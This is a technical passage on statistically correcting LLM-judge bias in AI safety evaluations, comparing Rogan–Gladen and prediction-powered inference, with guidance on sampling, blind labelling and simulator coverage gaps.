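A judge with a family preference has a different sensitivity for each target. Suppose two targets both commit violations in 20% of their turns, and the judge is less likely to notice those of its relative:

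| | Unrelated target | Related target |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 19% |
| After one pooled correction | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| After separate corrections | 20% | 20% |

The pooled correction uses the average sensitivity, 0.825. It gets the average of the two targets right but widens the false gap between them from three points to almost four. The formula subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both targets' rates and then divides both by 0.775, which increases the difference between them. An evaluator who publishes "human-calibrated" scores from one pooled anchor set could therefore exaggerate the judge's favouritism.

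Separate corrections work only if the human labels are right, the judge does better than chance (Se + Sp above 1), and its error rates on the anchor set also hold for the transcripts being corrected. The last condition can fail when a developer updates a target. If the new version commits fewer blatant violations but just as many subtle ones, the judge will catch a smaller share of all violations than it did in the old anchor set.

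*Prediction-powered inference* uses the labels differently. It takes the judge's average over all *N* scored turns and adds the average difference between people and judge on *n* labelled turns:

π̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

*f* is the judge's verdict and *Y* is the human label, each equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For the related target above, the judge misses violations in 5% of all turns and raises false alarms in 4%, so the second term adds one point to the reported 19%. For the unrelated target, it misses violations in 2% and raises false alarms in 4%, so the term subtracts two points from the reported 22%, and both corrected rates are 20%.

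This method needs correct labels and a labelled sample drawn at random, or with known probabilities, from the same population as the scored turns. It works even if the judge's sensitivity varies between kinds of turn. Unlike this method, the Rogan–Gladen formula can use error rates from one batch to correct a new batch with a different violation rate, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

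The methods also differ in precision. Suppose people label 200 random turns from the related target, and the judge scores another 2,400 (200 conversations with 12 scored turns each). If turns are independent, the standard errors are roughly:

| Method | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points |

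In this case, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly worse than using the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, and only about 40 labelled turns contain violations that can be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Prediction-powered inference draws on both the labels and the judge's scores, and is as precise as about 310 human labels alone.

Even 200 labels per target are too few for a close comparison. The standard error of the difference between the two targets is then about three points, as large as the false gap that the correction is supposed to remove. Halving it would take about 1,700 labels per target, or more if errors cluster within conversations.

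### Whether a correction carries over

In *MELISSA*, a model judge scored 100 technical interviews conducted by AI systems, and experts annotated the same interviews. A bias correction learned from the experts' judgements cut the judge's error by more than half without retraining. *MELISSA* infers that the models could tell good interviews from bad ones but used the scale poorly. GPT-4o-mini with the correction outperformed Claude 3.5 without it, which is useful for a team with a small budget, but the comparison doesn't show which would be better if both had the correction. Optional steps in which a model audited the scores gave mixed results and often changed scores that were already accurate.

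Bodhwani and colleagues had less success using human ratings to reweight their judge's scores by persona. They tried this because the judge's bias seemed to vary with the type of simulated customer. On the data used to fit the weights, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the agents' real success rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left out one persona group at a time and tested the correction on it, the correlation was 0.68, below the uncorrected 0.71. Combining the four judges also failed on held-out agents.

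The two findings are compatible. A judge that scores everything half a point too high will probably do the same in the next batch, and a few human labels are enough to detect the error. A separate adjustment for each persona has more parameters to fit, and a correction fitted to impatient customers may not apply to anxious ones.

This makes family preference hard to correct, because the correction requires that kind of separate adjustment for each target. The judge's sensitivity to violations by one Claude model is not a safe estimate of its sensitivity to violations by another. An evaluator who wants to reuse a correction should first fit it without any data from one target, then check whether it improves that target's score. If it doesn't, each new target needs its own labels.

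### Choosing the turns that people label

An anchor set drawn only from flagged turns would leave out every violation that the judge passed. For the related target above, the judge flags 456 of 2,400 turns. People who reviewed all 456 would confirm 360 and reject 96, so they would report a violation rate of 15% instead of the true 20%.

The anchor set therefore has to include turns with a "no", and the evaluator has to record how likely each turn was to be chosen. Suppose people label 100 of the flagged turns and 300 of the passed ones, and find 79 and 19 violations. Scaling each group up to its full size gives

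456 × 79/100 + 1,944 × 19/300 ≈ 360 + 123 = 483 violations,

or 20.1% of the turns. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 360/483, or about 75%. Without the scaling, the evaluator would see that the judge had caught 79 of 98 violations and overstate its sensitivity at 81%.

The same scaling works if people label a larger share of the most suspicious passed turns, such as those a second judge flagged, and a small share of the rest. Each violation found among the rest then represents many others. Verdicts of "not applicable" need their own group.

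Credit items also need labels for both "yes" and "no" answers. The evaluator should draw a separate sample for each target and each important item, because a judge's bias can differ between targets and between items.

The people who label the turns should not see the judge's verdict, its quote or the target's name. If they see that the judge passed turn 8, some will give the turn the benefit of the doubt, and the judge's sensitivity will look better than it is. At least two people should label each turn independently. If they can't agree, as may happen with turn 8, the evaluator can calculate the corrected rate once with the disputed turns as violations and once without them. If the ranking changes between the two, it depends on how people interpret the item, and more labels will not settle it.

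### Failures that the simulator never elicits

Human labels on simulated transcripts can at best reveal the true violation rate in those transcripts. The rate in real use also depends on which situations real users create. If *c* is a type of situation and *v*(*c*) is the target's failure rate in it, then

real failure rate = Σ *P*_real(*c*) × *v*(*c*),

while the simulation measures the same sum with *P*_sim(*c*) in place of *P*_real(*c*).

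When the simulator produces a situation too rarely, the evaluator can weight each conversation containing it by *P*_real(*c*)/*P*_sim(*c*). For example, if users disclose thoughts of self-harm in 4% of real conversations and 2% of simulated ones, each simulated conversation with a disclosure counts twice. The evaluator has to estimate the real frequency, but the simulated conversations already show how the target responds.

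If the simulator never produces the situation, *P*_sim(*c*) is zero and there is nothing to weight. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that 2% of real users disclose such thoughts in slang the simulator doesn't know, and that the target misses half of those disclosures. This adds one percentage point to the real failure rate, and people would not find it even if they labeled every simulated turn perfectly.

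The evaluator needs different conversations to close this gap. Clinicians can write the missing situation into a scenario, or another simulator may happen to produce it, but both methods require the clinicians or the simulator to supply the slang. Real conversations already contain it, and the evaluator can label them if the users have agreed. A random sample of 300 would include about six of these disclosures, too few to measure how often the target misses them but enough to show that the simulator has left them out.
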